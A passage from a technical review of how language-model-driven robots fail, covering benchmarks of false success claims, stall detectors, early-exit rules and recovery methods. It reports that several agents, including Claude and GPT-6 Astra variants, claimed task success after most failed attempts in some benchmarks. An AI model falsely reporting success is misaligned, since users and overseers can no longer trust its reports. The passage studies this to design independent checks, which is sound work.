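The share of episodes with a false report fell by 23.0 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 9.2 for Gemini. It changed by less than 5 points for the other eight models. Claude's result is the best evidence in this test that failed actions lead to false claims, because the only new information it received was about actions. The signals also kept Claude working longer, increasing its average run from 6.8 to 10.8 steps.

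Yet Claude's B rose by only 0.9 points, and the share of episodes without a report rose by 8.5 points. The remaining 14 or so of the 23 points must be honest reports of failure or runs that the simulator stopped for invalid actions. If most were honest reports, the signals helped Claude's user more than the rise in B indicates, because a robot that says it couldn't fetch the milk is more useful than one that falsely says it did.

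### False claims by newer agents

The VIGIL models are mostly older or smaller than today's best, and two later benchmarks tested stronger ones. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, with three attempts at each. The agents got ordinary camera images and contact readings, and had to work out distances themselves. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks, such as the Tower of Hanoi and setting a table, and gave the agents depth cameras and an object detector. Neither benchmark told the agents whether they had succeeded.

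Each row of the table pairs a model with a harness, the software that runs the model and passes its commands to the robot. Codex is OpenAI's harness, and Claude Code is Anthropic's. The success rates for *RUIBench* and the last column for all rows are calculated from the published percentages and counts.

| Agent | Source | Success rate | Failed attempts that ended in a success claim | Success claims that were true |
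|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Lyu and colleagues | 73% | 15.0% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5, reference harness | Lyu and colleagues | 49% | 34.2% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | Lyu and colleagues | 45% | 26.8% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Bai and colleagues | 72% | 70.9% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | Bai and colleagues | 70% | 82.1% | 74% |

In *RUIBench*, a success claim from Claude Code carried almost no information about whether the task was done. Claude Code succeeded in about 70% of its episodes, and only 74% of its claims were true, because it claimed success after nearly every success and most failures. In *CodeActionBench*, by contrast, a claim from GPT-6 Astra raised the chance that the task was done from 73% to 95%.

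The same model, in the same company's harness, made false claims after 15.0% of its failures in one test and 70.9% in the other. The 15.0% comes from only 3 of 20 attempts, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 38%. Even the upper end is far below 70.9%, so something other than the model must account for much of the difference.

The way an agent ends a run may contribute to false claims of success. In *CodeActionBench*, an agent is instructed to use a "done" command both when it has finished and when it can't go on. The command includes a yes-or-no success claim, so the agent has to report whether it succeeded every time it stops. *RUIBench* has separate commands for completing the task and giving up, and an agent that uses the first has already claimed success. An agent that can't make progress might still choose that command by default.

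General warnings probably matter less. When Chen and colleagues removed the two warnings against premature success reports from VIGIL's prompt, B changed by less than 5 points in all 20 open models they retested. They didn't retest the commercial models.

Limits on time and tool calls also affect the percentage of failed attempts that end in a false claim, because a run that is cut off can't make one. In *CodeActionBench*, the percentage for Claude Opus 5 was 34.2% with the reference harness (13 of 38) and 26.8% with Claude Code (11 of 41). But 11 of the failed attempts with the reference harness and 18 of those with Claude Code reached a limit. Among the failed attempts in which the agent did make a claim, the claim was false in 48% with either set-up (13 of 27 and 11 of 23). Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, nearly always because it had reached a limit, so its low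 number of false claims can't be used to judge its honesty.

The interface can change how often failures end in a false success claim, even within one benchmark. Bai and colleagues compared Claude Code giving one command at a time with the same agent writing short programs. The agent claimed success in 27 of 38 failures (71%) with single commands and in 19 of 22 (86%) with programs. Although the share was higher with programs, there were fewer false claims in total because the agent failed less often.

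Some tasks are also harder to judge because the final state may not show whether the agent followed the rules. *CodeActionBench* scores 21 of its 25 tasks by where objects are at the end. Several tasks in *RUIBench* also restrict how the agent does the task, such as by letting it lift only one of four shells to find a coin. An agent that has lifted two shells has failed, even if the coin is now visible.

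An agent could also claim success because it misunderstood the task. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on unusual rules, such as an arbitrary order for stacking objects, by having them operate a simulated robot through an on-screen control panel. GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of the questions about these rules correctly but completed only 20% of the tasks. At least for this model, knowing the goal wasn't the main difficulty, so a final check should concentrate on what the robot has actually done.

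### Checking an action and checking the task

A builder can check whether the robot's last action worked or whether the whole task is done. Suppose a robot is told to put a carton of milk on the table but puts it on the kitchen counter. A check of the last action might confirm that the gripper opened over a surface and the carton stayed there, so the robot would pass. A check of the whole task would catch the mistake because the milk is not on the table. In one of Bai and colleagues' real-robot trials, a program placed three dominoes without checking the distance between them, and the agent then declared the task complete. Checking that each domino was standing would not have revealed the spacing problem.

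Bai and colleagues tested checks that ran after every grasp and placement, using only the robot's own sensors and cameras. The checks were right for 97.3% of grasps and 80.0% of placements, judged against 149 human labels. Claude Code then ran 60 episodes without the checks, 60 in which it received a report of each failed action, and 60 in which the system also retried failed actions automatically. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

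| Version | Successes | Failures | Failures that ended in a success claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 44 | 16 | 14 (87.5%) |
| Failed actions reported | 44 | 16 | 13 (81.2%) |
| Failed actions reported and retried | 40 | 20 | 15 (75.0%) |

With automatic retries, the number of false claims rose from 14 to 15. The share of failures with a false claim fell from 87.5% to 75.0%, but only because there were four more failures, most of which the agent did not claim as successes. The success rate fell from 73.3% to 66.7%, and only 2 of the 32 automatic corrections rescued a failed grasp. With 60 episodes per version, all of these differences could be due to chance, so neither version appears to have helped noticeably.

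Action checks are still useful because they can reveal an empty gripper before the robot drives away, when it's still easy to try again. But they don't establish whether the task is done.

On 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues gave a model only the last camera images the agent had received and asked it to judge the result. The model recognised the failure behind 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same model that had made the false claims. The agent had therefore received enough evidence to detect most of these failures, and the model could interpret that evidence, at least when it started without the history of the run.

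It isn't clear why starting afresh helps so much. The agent's history contains its own statements that earlier steps had worked, and it may continue that pattern, much like the models in the running-sum experiment. It may also help that the judge had only one question to answer, while the agent had to carry out a task. Another possible reason is that the agents often didn't check the scene again. Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without another look, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way. A builder can use the fresh check without knowing which of these explanations is right.

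A final image may also show small errors too poorly to judge. In the T-shirt folding task, a 2 cm error covers only about eight pixels in the head camera's image, too few for any judge to detect it reliably. On the real robot, the two cameras' position estimates for the same object sometimes differed by up to 1.5 cm.

### A checking procedure

For the milk robot, these results suggest the following procedure, which no one has yet tested as a whole:

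1. Before the run, write the goal as a few facts that someone could check, such as "the carton is on the table", "it is upright" and "the gripper is empty". List separately any rules about the way there, such as "the fridge door is closed before the robot drives off", and have the program record these as they happen.
2. When the robot wants to report success, have it move its arm out of the way and take new pictures of the table. A picture of the shelf where the carton used to be is also useful.
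3. Give the pictures and the list of facts to a separate model, or to the same model without the run's history. Leave out the robot's own account. For each fact, the answer can be "yes", "no" or "can't tell".
4. Compare the answers with direct readings where there are any. If the gripper's sensor shows that it is still holding something, the robot hasn't put the milk down, whatever the judge made of the picture.
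5. Allow a success report only if every answer is "yes". After a "can't tell", take another picture from a different side. After a "no", return the missing fact to the planner, and if the robot can't fix it within a set number of attempts, have it report the failure.

The judge will make mistakes of its own. Let s be the share of success claims that are true, d the share of false claims that the judge detects, and f the share of true claims that it wrongly rejects. After the check, the share of accepted claims that are true is

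s(1 − f) / [s(1 − f) + (1 − s)(1 − d)].

Of every 100 claims from Claude Code in *RUIBench*, 74 are true and 26 are false. If the judge detects 70.2% of the false claims, as it did on the 23 tasks, it rejects about 18 and accepts about 8. If it also wrongly rejects 5% of the true claims, it loses about 4 correct completions, and 90% of the claims it accepts are true. If it wrongly rejects 20%, it loses about 15 correct completions, but 88% of the accepted claims are still true. A builder who looks only at accepted claims will therefore overlook the correct completions that the judge rejected.

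This problem grows as the robot improves. If 95 of 100 claims are true, the same judge with a 20% false-alarm rate rejects 19 true claims and only 3 or 4 false ones, so more than four out of five of its rejections are wrong. A robot that acts on them may pick up the milk it has just delivered and drop it. When the judge rejects a claim, the robot should first look again from another angle, and move objects only if that look confirms the problem.

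Repeated checks also give a false claim more chances to pass, as in Soh and Lim's example. If a carton wrongly appears to be on the table in a picture, it will probably appear that way when the same picture is checked again, so every new check should use new pictures.

A builder has to measure d and f on runs whose true outcome is known, either from a simulator or from a person in the kitchen. The test set needs plenty of failed runs to measure d and plenty of successful runs to measure f. It should also include near misses, such as a carton on the counter beside the table or lying on its side, since an empty table is easy to judge. Small samples can be misleading, because a judge that wrongly rejects none of 30 correct completions could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 10%.

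## Recognising a stall and deciding when to stop

A robot can stall without claiming success or repeating an action, and then neither the final check on success claims nor a loop detector will catch it. For example, the milk robot might notice that its gripper is empty and then stay in front of the open fridge.

A robot has stalled if it makes too little progress over a set period, its actions don't repeat in a pattern, and it has no good reason to wait. A program should test for all three conditions. Otherwise "stalled" becomes a label for any failure that fits no other category, as it did for 30% of the failed runs that Shi and colleagues classified.

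### Good reasons for standing still

Several other situations look like a stall from outside, but the log usually shows the difference:

| Situation | What the log shows | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a person | A question or request without an answer | The answer or a time limit |
| Slow computation | A call to a model or program that hasn't returned | The result or a time limit |
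| Behavioural loop | The same action or short sequence, over and over | A different action |
| Justified stop | A specific hazard or fault, such as a pressed emergency stop | Evidence that the hazard has gone |
| Stall | None of these, and no progress | A diagnosis, then a new action or a request for help |

The program should also check whether the robot has already achieved its goal, since a robot that has delivered the milk but not reported it makes no further progress either.

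A program that measures only elapsed time can easily flag slow computation as a stall, because one call to a large model can take longer than several arm movements. Counting only decisions has a different problem: the program will never detect a call that hangs, since no more decisions follow. A builder can count decisions to measure progress and set a time limit on every call.

Robots can also fail by not waiting long enough. In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), language models controlled a small wheeled robot with a tray in an office. In one task, the robot delivered butter and had to wait until the user confirmed taking it. The six models did this in 3 of 30 runs, while people steering the same robot did so about two thirds of the time. In one run, Grok 4 announced the delivery and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later. A detector that treated every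 pause as a stall would encourage this mistake.

### A detector with a window and a threshold

A simple stall detector measures how much closer the robot has come to its target over the last few steps. Johnsen and Levorato (2026), in *WayFinder*, use one for simulated drones. If d(t) is the straight-line distance to the target at step t, and N is the length of the window, then progress is

Δ(t) = d(t − N) − min{d(t − N), …, d(t)}.

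The detector registers a stall when progress, Δ(t), is below the minimum acceptable level, ε. It needs N steps of history before it can start.

Suppose the milk robot has to drive to the table and a kitchen counter stands in between. In one invented run it takes a detour around the counter, and in another it stops in front of it. These are its distances to the table in metres:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
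|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Stuck | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With N = 3 and ε = 0.5 metres, the detector registers a stall at step 5 in both runs, because Δ(5) = 4.0 − 4.0 = 0. That is correct for the stuck robot but a false alarm for the one taking a detour. With N = 6, the detour no longer triggers the detector, since Δ(8) = 4.0 − 3.2 = 0.8. But the detector now registers the real stall only at step 8, six steps after the robot last made progress. Johnsen and Levorato describe the same trade-off. Their detector sometimes reacts when a drone is flying around a large obstacle. A longer window reduces these false alarms but delays detection, so the drone also needs a longer time limit.

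The threshold involves a similar choice. A robot that approaches the table carefully at 5 cm per step gains only 30 cm in six steps, so a threshold of 50 cm would count it as stalled. If the threshold is very low, noise can look like progress. When each distance reading is typically off by 10 cm, a robot that hasn't moved will appear to gain about 13 cm over a window of six steps, because the rule uses the lowest reading. A threshold of 5 cm would often miss that stall.

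A better measure of distance can avoid part of this trade-off. If the robot already knows where the counter is, it can measure the distance left along the route around it, so every step of the detour counts as progress.

The rule also detects many loops, since a drone that flies back and forth gets no closer to its target. Johnsen and Levorato want this because they respond to loops and stalls in the same way. A builder who wants to treat them differently can apply a repetition rule first.

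### Why robots stall

A planner can run out of possible actions. For example, if a robot misses a grasp but records that its gripper holds the milk, the planner can't choose to try the grasp again. If a sensor check then finds the gripper empty and blocks "put down milk", the robot can do neither until something corrects the record. A planner therefore needs at least one action that is nearly always possible, such as taking a new picture or asking for help.

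A learned policy can stall because it learned in training to stay still once stopped. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found this in simulated cars and called it the inertia problem. Their policy learned from demonstrations and received a camera image and the car's speed, which it needed to judge when to accelerate or brake. In the demonstrations, a car stopped at a red light is nearly always still stopped a moment later. The policy therefore learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it stopped too often and struggled to start again.

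Such data can be extremely imbalanced. If a car waits at a light for 30 seconds and the recording contains ten images a second, about 299 of the 300 images show a stopped car that should stay stopped, and only the last shows one that should drive off. A policy that never starts from a standstill would be right 99.7% of the time, even if it ignored the traffic light. A policy that learns this behaviour can turn a small error, such as stopping briefly for a shadow, into a lasting stall, because the car's speed is now zero.

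Codevilla and colleagues responded by training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image. This pushes it to learn visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light, so it depends less on the speed reading.

The problem persisted despite this remedy. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Samsami, Bahari and colleagues point out that speeding the car up in some situations can reduce inertia but may cause collisions, and they propose treating the two problems together. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) still describes imitation-trained cars that stop and stay stopped whenever their speed is close to zero. One earlier remedy it mentions is disturbing the car during data collection so that the recordings include recoveries from unusual situations.

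These papers concern cars, but a robot arm that receives its own joint speeds could plausibly learn the same habit, especially from people who pause before they grasp. A builder can test for this by changing the speed input while leaving the images as they are. If the arm freezes when only its speed reading drops to zero, inertia is a likely cause. *CausalVAD* (2026) changes a driving model's speed input in this way, setting it to zero or to 100 metres per second, but it uses "inertia bias" to mean a tendency to keep going straight, which is a different problem.

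Sometimes the planner chooses a reasonable action, but a lower-level controller blocks it. The drones in WayFinder have a safety program that halts any movement before it causes a collision. The flight policy must then choose again, and if it keeps choosing the blocked movement, the drone stays where it is. In the kitchen, a similar program might stop the arm because its elbow is too close to the fridge door. If the planner only waits for a "finished" message, it will wait indefinitely. The controller should report that it has blocked the movement and why, and the planner should stop waiting after a set time. Research has also shown that an attacker can make a robot freeze.

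### Asking a larger model for a way out

WayFinder normally flies a drone using a small policy trained by reinforcement learning in a single simulated neighbourhood. When the stall detector triggers, the system pauses this policy and sends a map to Gemma 3, a larger model that accepts text and images. The map shows known obstacles, the drone's path so far and any earlier suggestions that failed. Gemma 3 returns the coordinates of an intermediate point. The policy flies the drone there and then on towards the original target.

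Johnsen and Levorato compared three sizes of Gemma in four simulated environments, giving Gemma a complete map. "Rescued" is the share of runs that the small policy had failed alone but completed with Gemma's help. "Spoiled" is the share that it had completed alone but failed with Gemma involved. Each cell gives the results for the models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters.

| Environment | Success without Gemma | Rescued | Spoiled |
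|---|---|---|---|
| AirSimNH (houses and streets) | 84.9% | 59.6 / 67.5 / 77.7% | 1.2 / 0.6 / 0.6% |
| Blocks (simple shapes) | 83.7% | 36.0 / 31.6 / 53.5% | 0 / 0.2 / 0% |
| Coastline (large and open) | 63.7% | 33.1 / 40.9 / 52.4% | 9.6 / 8.7 / 7.9% |
| CityEnviron (dense city) | 44.6% | 25.6 / 37.7 / 48.0% | 1.8 / 2.7 / 1.0% |

The largest model rescued the most runs everywhere. On the coast, however, false alarms and bad suggestions did substantial harm, which the rescue rate alone does not show. Out of every 100 runs there, the smallest model rescued about 12 and spoiled about 6, while the largest rescued 19 and spoiled 5.

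The largest Gemma model rescued 56.8% of failed runs when it received only what the drone's sensors had seen so far, rather than a complete map. The rate ranged from 50.8% to 80.7% depending on the environment. Without the list of earlier suggestions, the overall rate fell to 48.0%, and the drone could get stuck in a loop because Gemma kept proposing the same point. Leaving out the written coordinates lowered the overall rate from 56.8% to 12.3%, while leaving out the picture lowered it only to 55.6%.

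A new waypoint can help a robot that can't find its way around a counter, but not one standing at the fridge with an empty gripper. The tests also included only targets the drone could reach, so they don't show whether the system would give up on an impossible task.

### Giving up early

Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, studied when language-model agents should give up. In their first method, they added an instruction to the agent's own prompt that it may exit when it has finished or further progress is unlikely. In their second, they separately asked the same model after every step whether the run should end, yes or no. The prompt for this check instructed the model to look for repetition, lack of progress, a finished task or a task that had become impossible.

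They also proposed two measures. Redundancy steps are the steps after the agent last achieved a new part of the goal:

RS = n_total − n_subgoal,

where n_total is the length of the run and n_subgoal is the step at which the agent last achieved something new. A successful run counts as having none. Progress degradation is the progress lost by exiting:

PD = max(PR_ref − PR_exit, 0),

where PR_ref is the share of the goal that the agent achieves without early exit, and PR_exit is the share it achieves with it.

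Suppose the milk task has four parts and the robot completes the second at step 12, then achieves nothing more by step 40. It has wasted 28 steps. Exiting at step 15 would have wasted only 3 steps and lost no progress. Exiting at step 8, with only one part complete, would have lost 25 percentage points of progress.

PD can make early exit look worse than it is, because it includes losses but not gains. In one comparison, average progress rose from 81.1% to 84.0% with early exit, but PD was still 5.8 points because some runs turned out worse while others turned out better.

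The table shows success rates and average steps in the text version of ALFWorld, with a limit of 40 steps:

| Model | No early exit | Exit instruction | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1%, 33.4 steps | 14.2%, 15.9 steps | 20.9%, 9.6 steps |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1%, 19.0 steps | 61.2%, 13.8 steps | 70.2%, 13.4 steps |
| Mistral 7B | 20.9%, 34.8 steps | 14.9%, 23.9 steps | 11.2%, 24.9 steps |
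| Mistral 24B | 58.2%, 25.9 steps | 31.3%, 17.4 steps | 57.5%, 20.5 steps |

Lu and colleagues call the losses minor, but that is true of only some of these results. Mistral 24B saved about a fifth of its steps and lost almost nothing with the separate check, but it lost nearly half its successes with the exit instruction. In BabyAI, where an agent moves through a simple grid world, the separate check cut Llama 8B's average run from 27.1 steps to 6.6, but also cut its success rate from 41.1% to 16.1%. A builder therefore has to test an exit rule with the particular model and task. Requiring both methods to agree before an exit usually preserved more successes but saved fewer steps.

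The steps saved by stopping early are most useful if another model can use them. In another test, Mistral 24B handed over to Llama 70B when the separate check signalled a stop, and the two shared a limit of 40 steps. Success rose by more than 10% compared with Mistral working alone. Llama finished about 15 tasks this way, including 7 that Mistral had failed even with all 40 steps. In two other tasks, the check stopped Mistral early, although Mistral had completed them when working alone. Llama had succeeded in 76.1% of tasks working alone from the start, so a handover makes most sense when the stronger model is too slow or expensive to use throughout.

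All of these tests took place in text, where an agent can quit without leaving a mess. A real robot may be holding a carton of milk over the floor when it decides to give up. If it can do so without creating new risks, it should first put the milk somewhere safe and close the fridge. It should then report what it has and hasn't done, because these exit rules cover both finished and hopeless tasks, and the user can't tell from the exit alone whether the milk has arrived.

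### A robot that could not dock

Sometimes a robot recognises that it needs help, but nothing acts on its request. Sharrock and colleagues at the AI testing company Andon Labs describe such a case from an early stage of their butter experiments. The robot's battery was running low and its charging dock had malfunctioned. Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model controlling the robot, tried to dock and got a timeout error.

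In its first reply, the model sensibly reported that the battery was at 19% and not charging, suggested checking that the dock was visible, and said a person might have to move the robot. After the second failure, it recommended manual intervention again. But the same instruction to redock appears in the log after each reply. More than 20 attempts later, the model was producing pages of mock error messages, therapy notes and a musical about docking.

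Andon Labs calls this "a complete meltdown" and says it was concerned at first but couldn't reproduce the behaviour in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt. The original failure was a loop rather than a stall, because the same request kept failing, but the same stopping rule would help with both. Since further attempts were of little use with the dock broken, the program could have stopped after two timeouts and alerted a person while the robot still had power.

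### When leaving a stop is dangerous

Standing still may be the safest option after a collision, although it has mostly been the problem in the cases discussed so far. A system that then tries to avoid blocking the road can do serious harm.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. Cruise (2024) later released an investigation that included a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, but its account is unfavourable to the car's software in important respects.

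The car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided the collision either. The car then braked to a stop within about 1.8 seconds. Less than a tenth of a second later, it drove forward about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph and dragging the pedestrian underneath it.

Exponent traced this second movement to a wrong diagnosis. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software had the wrong position for her. It classified the collision as a side impact, although she was in front of the car. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but this classification triggered a less severe response, pulling over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map made the software reject the spot as a stopping place.

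The software did not consistently recognise her as a person, but this did not affect this choice, because it responded to every object that wasn't a vehicle as it would to a pedestrian. The car stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact, when a mismatch in the rotation of its wheels caused the software to register a fault.

Pulling over can be sensible after a light scrape, since a car that stands in traffic is a hazard too. Let p be the probability that the diagnosis is wrong, B the benefit of moving if it is right, and H the harm of moving if it is wrong. Moving is worthwhile only if

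(1 − p)B > pH.

If the possible harm is 1,000 times the benefit, acting is justified only when the chance of a wrong diagnosis is below about 0.1%. There was no good reason to trust the car software's diagnosis that much after an impact with an unidentified object.

Better evidence was available from one of the car's side cameras, which showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected them but didn't keep track of them. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. Likewise, when the milk robot's arm stops after an unexpected contact in the fridge, it should stay still until a new picture shows that it has touched a shelf and not someone's hand.

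## Recovery when a language model plans the task

Qin and colleagues sort recovery methods by what they change after a check finds a problem. A method can change the input to the current policy, for example with a new prompt. It can change the executor, the part of the system that carries out the action, by switching from a learned grasping policy to a hand-written routine. It can change the order of tasks, so that the robot moves the juice aside before it reaches for the milk. Or it can change something outside the policy, such as the settings of the program that plans the arm's path. None of these changes gives the robot new abilities, so a robot with no skill for picking things up off the floor can't recover a fallen carton, whatever the plan.

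A builder also has to decide which state the robot should resume from. After a missed grasp, it can continue from the current state or first put everything back where it was, which is a task in itself. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) describes HALTER, a system that tidies a real scene between test runs by keeping a map of the objects and their relations. It restored a drawer task in 88% of cases, but in only 48% when it updated the map too rarely. A robot in the middle of a task has less time to restore the scene and can't undo some changes, such as spilled milk, so it usually has to continue from the current state.

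Finally, the robot needs a rule for when to stop retrying. Qin and colleagues describe a drone system that allows a fixed number of retries. Wang and colleagues' grasping system retries only if the gripper is empty. Otherwise, it stops or asks for clarification.

Within these limits, a planner has four main responses. In order of increasing effort, it can try again, supply a missing precondition, make a new plan from a fresh observation, or ask a person.

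### Trying again

A retry takes a few seconds and needs no new plan, but whether it is worth doing depends on why the robot missed. In the invented replays described earlier, a new grasp succeeded 13 times in 20 if the miss was bad luck, and 3 times in 20 if it was a habitual mistake. If the attempts are independent and a miss doesn't move the carton, two retries would recover about 88% of runs after an unlucky miss and 28% after a habitual one.

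If the robot has detected that its gripper is empty and stopped, a retry can end the stall. A retry can also prevent a false completion if it happens before the robot records that it is holding the milk. But a retry can't break a behavioural loop unless something about the attempt changes.

*FRAMES* (2026) gives a humanoid robot's recovery agent a record of the failed step, including the settings used and the evidence of failure. The agent can repeat the skill with different settings, approach from another side, release an unstable grip or request more observations. The system monitors this recovery action like any other. *STAR* (2025) adds an earlier step that determines whether repeating the action could solve the problem or the plan has to change.

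The recovery skill in *CarryOn* (2026) tries to restore the robot's grip and checks twice that it is holding the object. Passing these checks only allows the task to continue, and a separate judge still decides when the task is done. If recovery fails, the arm tries to return to an earlier pose. The system requests to resume the task even if that movement also fails, so the planner shouldn't assume that the arm is back in that pose.

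### Supplying a missing precondition

Some actions keep failing no matter how often the robot retries them. If the fridge door has swung shut, the robot can't grasp anything inside until it opens the door. Albinhassan and colleagues gave their planner hand-written preconditions to prevent such errors. In *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2025) instead used a language model to work out what was missing after an action failed.

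Their method has four stages, each with its own prompt. The model sees the task, the plan and a list of relevant objects, including what the robot is holding. Suppose "put milk on table" has just failed because the gripper is empty:

1. The model decides whether the failed step matters. If the robot had failed to wash a cup that was already clean, it would skip the step. Putting down the milk matters, so recovery continues.
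2. The model looks for missing preconditions. Here it adds "pick up milk", and the robot then tries the original step again.
3. If the model finds no missing precondition, it looks for a workaround that achieves the same purpose, such as using another carton.
4. If the plan ends and the task is still unsuccessful, the model compares the scene with the task and adds whatever is missing. It might notice that the milk is still in the fridge.

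Farag and colleagues tested this on TEACh, a set of simulated household tasks in which the agent has to work out what to do from a conversation between two people. A human player takes 117 actions on average to complete a task. A run fails after 1,000 actions or 30 failed ones, so pointless recovery attempts bring it closer to failure. Every version started from the same plans, written by GPT-4o.

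When GPT-4o also handled recovery, success rose from 24.9% to 36.5% on the "seen" part of the test and from 22.1% to 31.2% on the "unseen" part, relative increases of 47% and 41%. The 11.5% gain in the paper's summary is in percentage points and applies only to the seen part. A version that asked GPT-4o to reason about each failure without the four stages reached 30.9% on the seen part and 27.5% on the unseen part, so more than half of the gain came from asking for a recovery at all, and the rest came from the stages.

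Farag and colleagues also removed stages on the seen part. Its percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 181 tasks, which makes the size of each effect easier to judge:

| Version | Success rate | Tasks completed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| All four stages | 36.5% | 66 |
| Without stage 1 (importance) | 33.7% | 61 |
| Without stage 2 (preconditions) | 32.0% | 58 |
| Without stage 3 (workaround) | 35.4% | 64 |
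| Without stage 4 (after the plan) | 32.0% | 58 |
| Without stages 2 and 4 | 26.0% | 47 |
| No recovery | 24.9% | 45 |

The preconditions and the final reflection matter most. Removing either one reduces the number of completed tasks by 8, but removing both reduces it by 19, so each can make up for part of what the other misses. The two tasks gained from workarounds are too few to show that stage 3 helps. Its suggestions included using apples instead of lettuce in a salad, which a person might accept but the test's scoring program would mark as a failure.

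The model diagnosed missing preconditions too often. It reported them in 93% of the failed steps that reached stage 2, yet only 14% of the steps handled there then succeeded. The most common causes of failure were objects the agent couldn't find (41.1%) and standing in the wrong position (32.2%). Picking something up with a full hand, putting something down with an empty one and slicing without a knife together caused only about 10%. Adding an "open fridge" step doesn't help if the milk robot is standing too far to the left.

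Stage 1 can itself start a cascade. GPT-4o classified 66% of failed steps as important, but Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, classified only 25% that way. If a model wrongly classifies grasping the milk as unimportant, the robot will skip the grasp and drive to the table without the milk.

Supplying preconditions can break a loop if the robot can remove the cause of the failure, and it can end a stall in which the planner has no permitted action left. It can't prevent a false completion if no step has reported failure. Stage 4 can, but only if the robot can detect that the task is unfinished. A kitchen robot would need its own check for this, such as the fresh judgement of final images described earlier. It would also need to detect what it is holding. Farag and colleagues took this and other facts about objects directly from the simulator, so their agent never had to discover that "gripper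 holds milk" was false.

### Replanning from a fresh observation

If a new picture shows that the gripper is empty, the planner can delete "gripper holds milk" and plan another grasp. This can end loops and stalls caused by a wrong belief, and it removes one cause of false completion. It fails if the picture doesn't show the problem, or if the model keeps its old explanation despite the picture. It also takes longer than a retry, and the planner needs a signal for when to do it. MetaNav, for example, requests a correction when its search stops making progress.

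The *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), by the company StellarEdge AI, describes a harness that compares expected results with actual ones at three levels. GPT-6 Astra makes the decisions. The harness sends a movement to the robot only after showing the model a preview of the whole path.

After each movement within an action, the harness compares the gripper's position with the preview. By default, it stops the robot if the position is off by more than 10 mm or the angle by more than about 9 degrees. The model can also specify that the robot should stop if the gripper's opening is outside an expected range. For the milk, the expected gap between the fingers might be 7 cm. If they close completely, the arm stops before it lifts and withdraws. The harness then sends the model the measured error, a list of the movements that didn't run and a new picture, without attempting a repair itself.

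Before it acts again, the model compares the reported result with what it intended and names a likely cause of any difference. If the picture shows the carton 3 cm to the right of where the model expected it, the model can change the target. If the wrist hit the shelf, the model needs a different route. The harness warns the model when a new path returns to a place where an earlier movement failed, which makes an accidental loop less likely.

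Throughout the run, the model keeps a short list of facts its plan depends on. It marks each one "pending", "supported", "contradicted" or "unknown", and notes what evidence could change that label. For example, "gripper holds milk" stays pending until both the width of the gripper's opening and a picture taken after lifting support it. If several grasps from the front fail, the model should mark "the carton can be reached from the front" as contradicted and try another approach. This guards against longer loops in which the robot varies the details of its attempts but never rechecks the assumption behind them.

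One recorded run shows how these levels work together. The robot was swapping two T-shaped blocks when the blue one slipped from its right gripper onto the table. The arm's movement still registered as completed, but the gripper had closed fully, a sign that it was empty. The model marked the claim that the gripper held the blue block as contradicted, kept the pink block's placement as supported, and finished the task with the left arm.

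On RoboDojo, Auriga raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 22.5% with a simpler harness to 57.7%. In a sample of 210 runs, StellarEdge AI also let the model move objects directly along paths it chose, without using the arm. The success rate was 76.2%, compared with 59.2% for Auriga on the same runs, which suggests that many of Auriga's failures came from carrying out the model's decisions rather than from the decisions themselves.

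The checks' contribution is harder to determine. The table shows the results when StellarEdge AI removed parts of the system. The rows use different sets of tasks, so each result can be compared only with the full system's result in the same row.

| Part removed | Successes without it | Successes with the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for measuring positions in 3D | 30 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Warnings about tight spaces in the preview | 31 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
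| Stop when a movement misses its target | 34 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Preview before moving | 36 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Review and reports for movements started by programs | 20 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The largest difference in the 50-run tests came from knowing where things are. With the automatic stop, only two more runs succeeded, which could be chance. A version that paused after every use of the gripper succeeded in 37 of 50 runs, compared with 42 when the model chose when to pause, so more frequent pauses don't necessarily help. No experiment removed only the list of beliefs, so its separate effect is unknown.

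The last row is the most relevant to false completion. Without review and reports, the model's programs started 120 physical actions, and three of those actions stopped early. All three programs still returned the normal exit code, one of them after issuing eight more actions. A planner that relied on that code would have recorded false successes.

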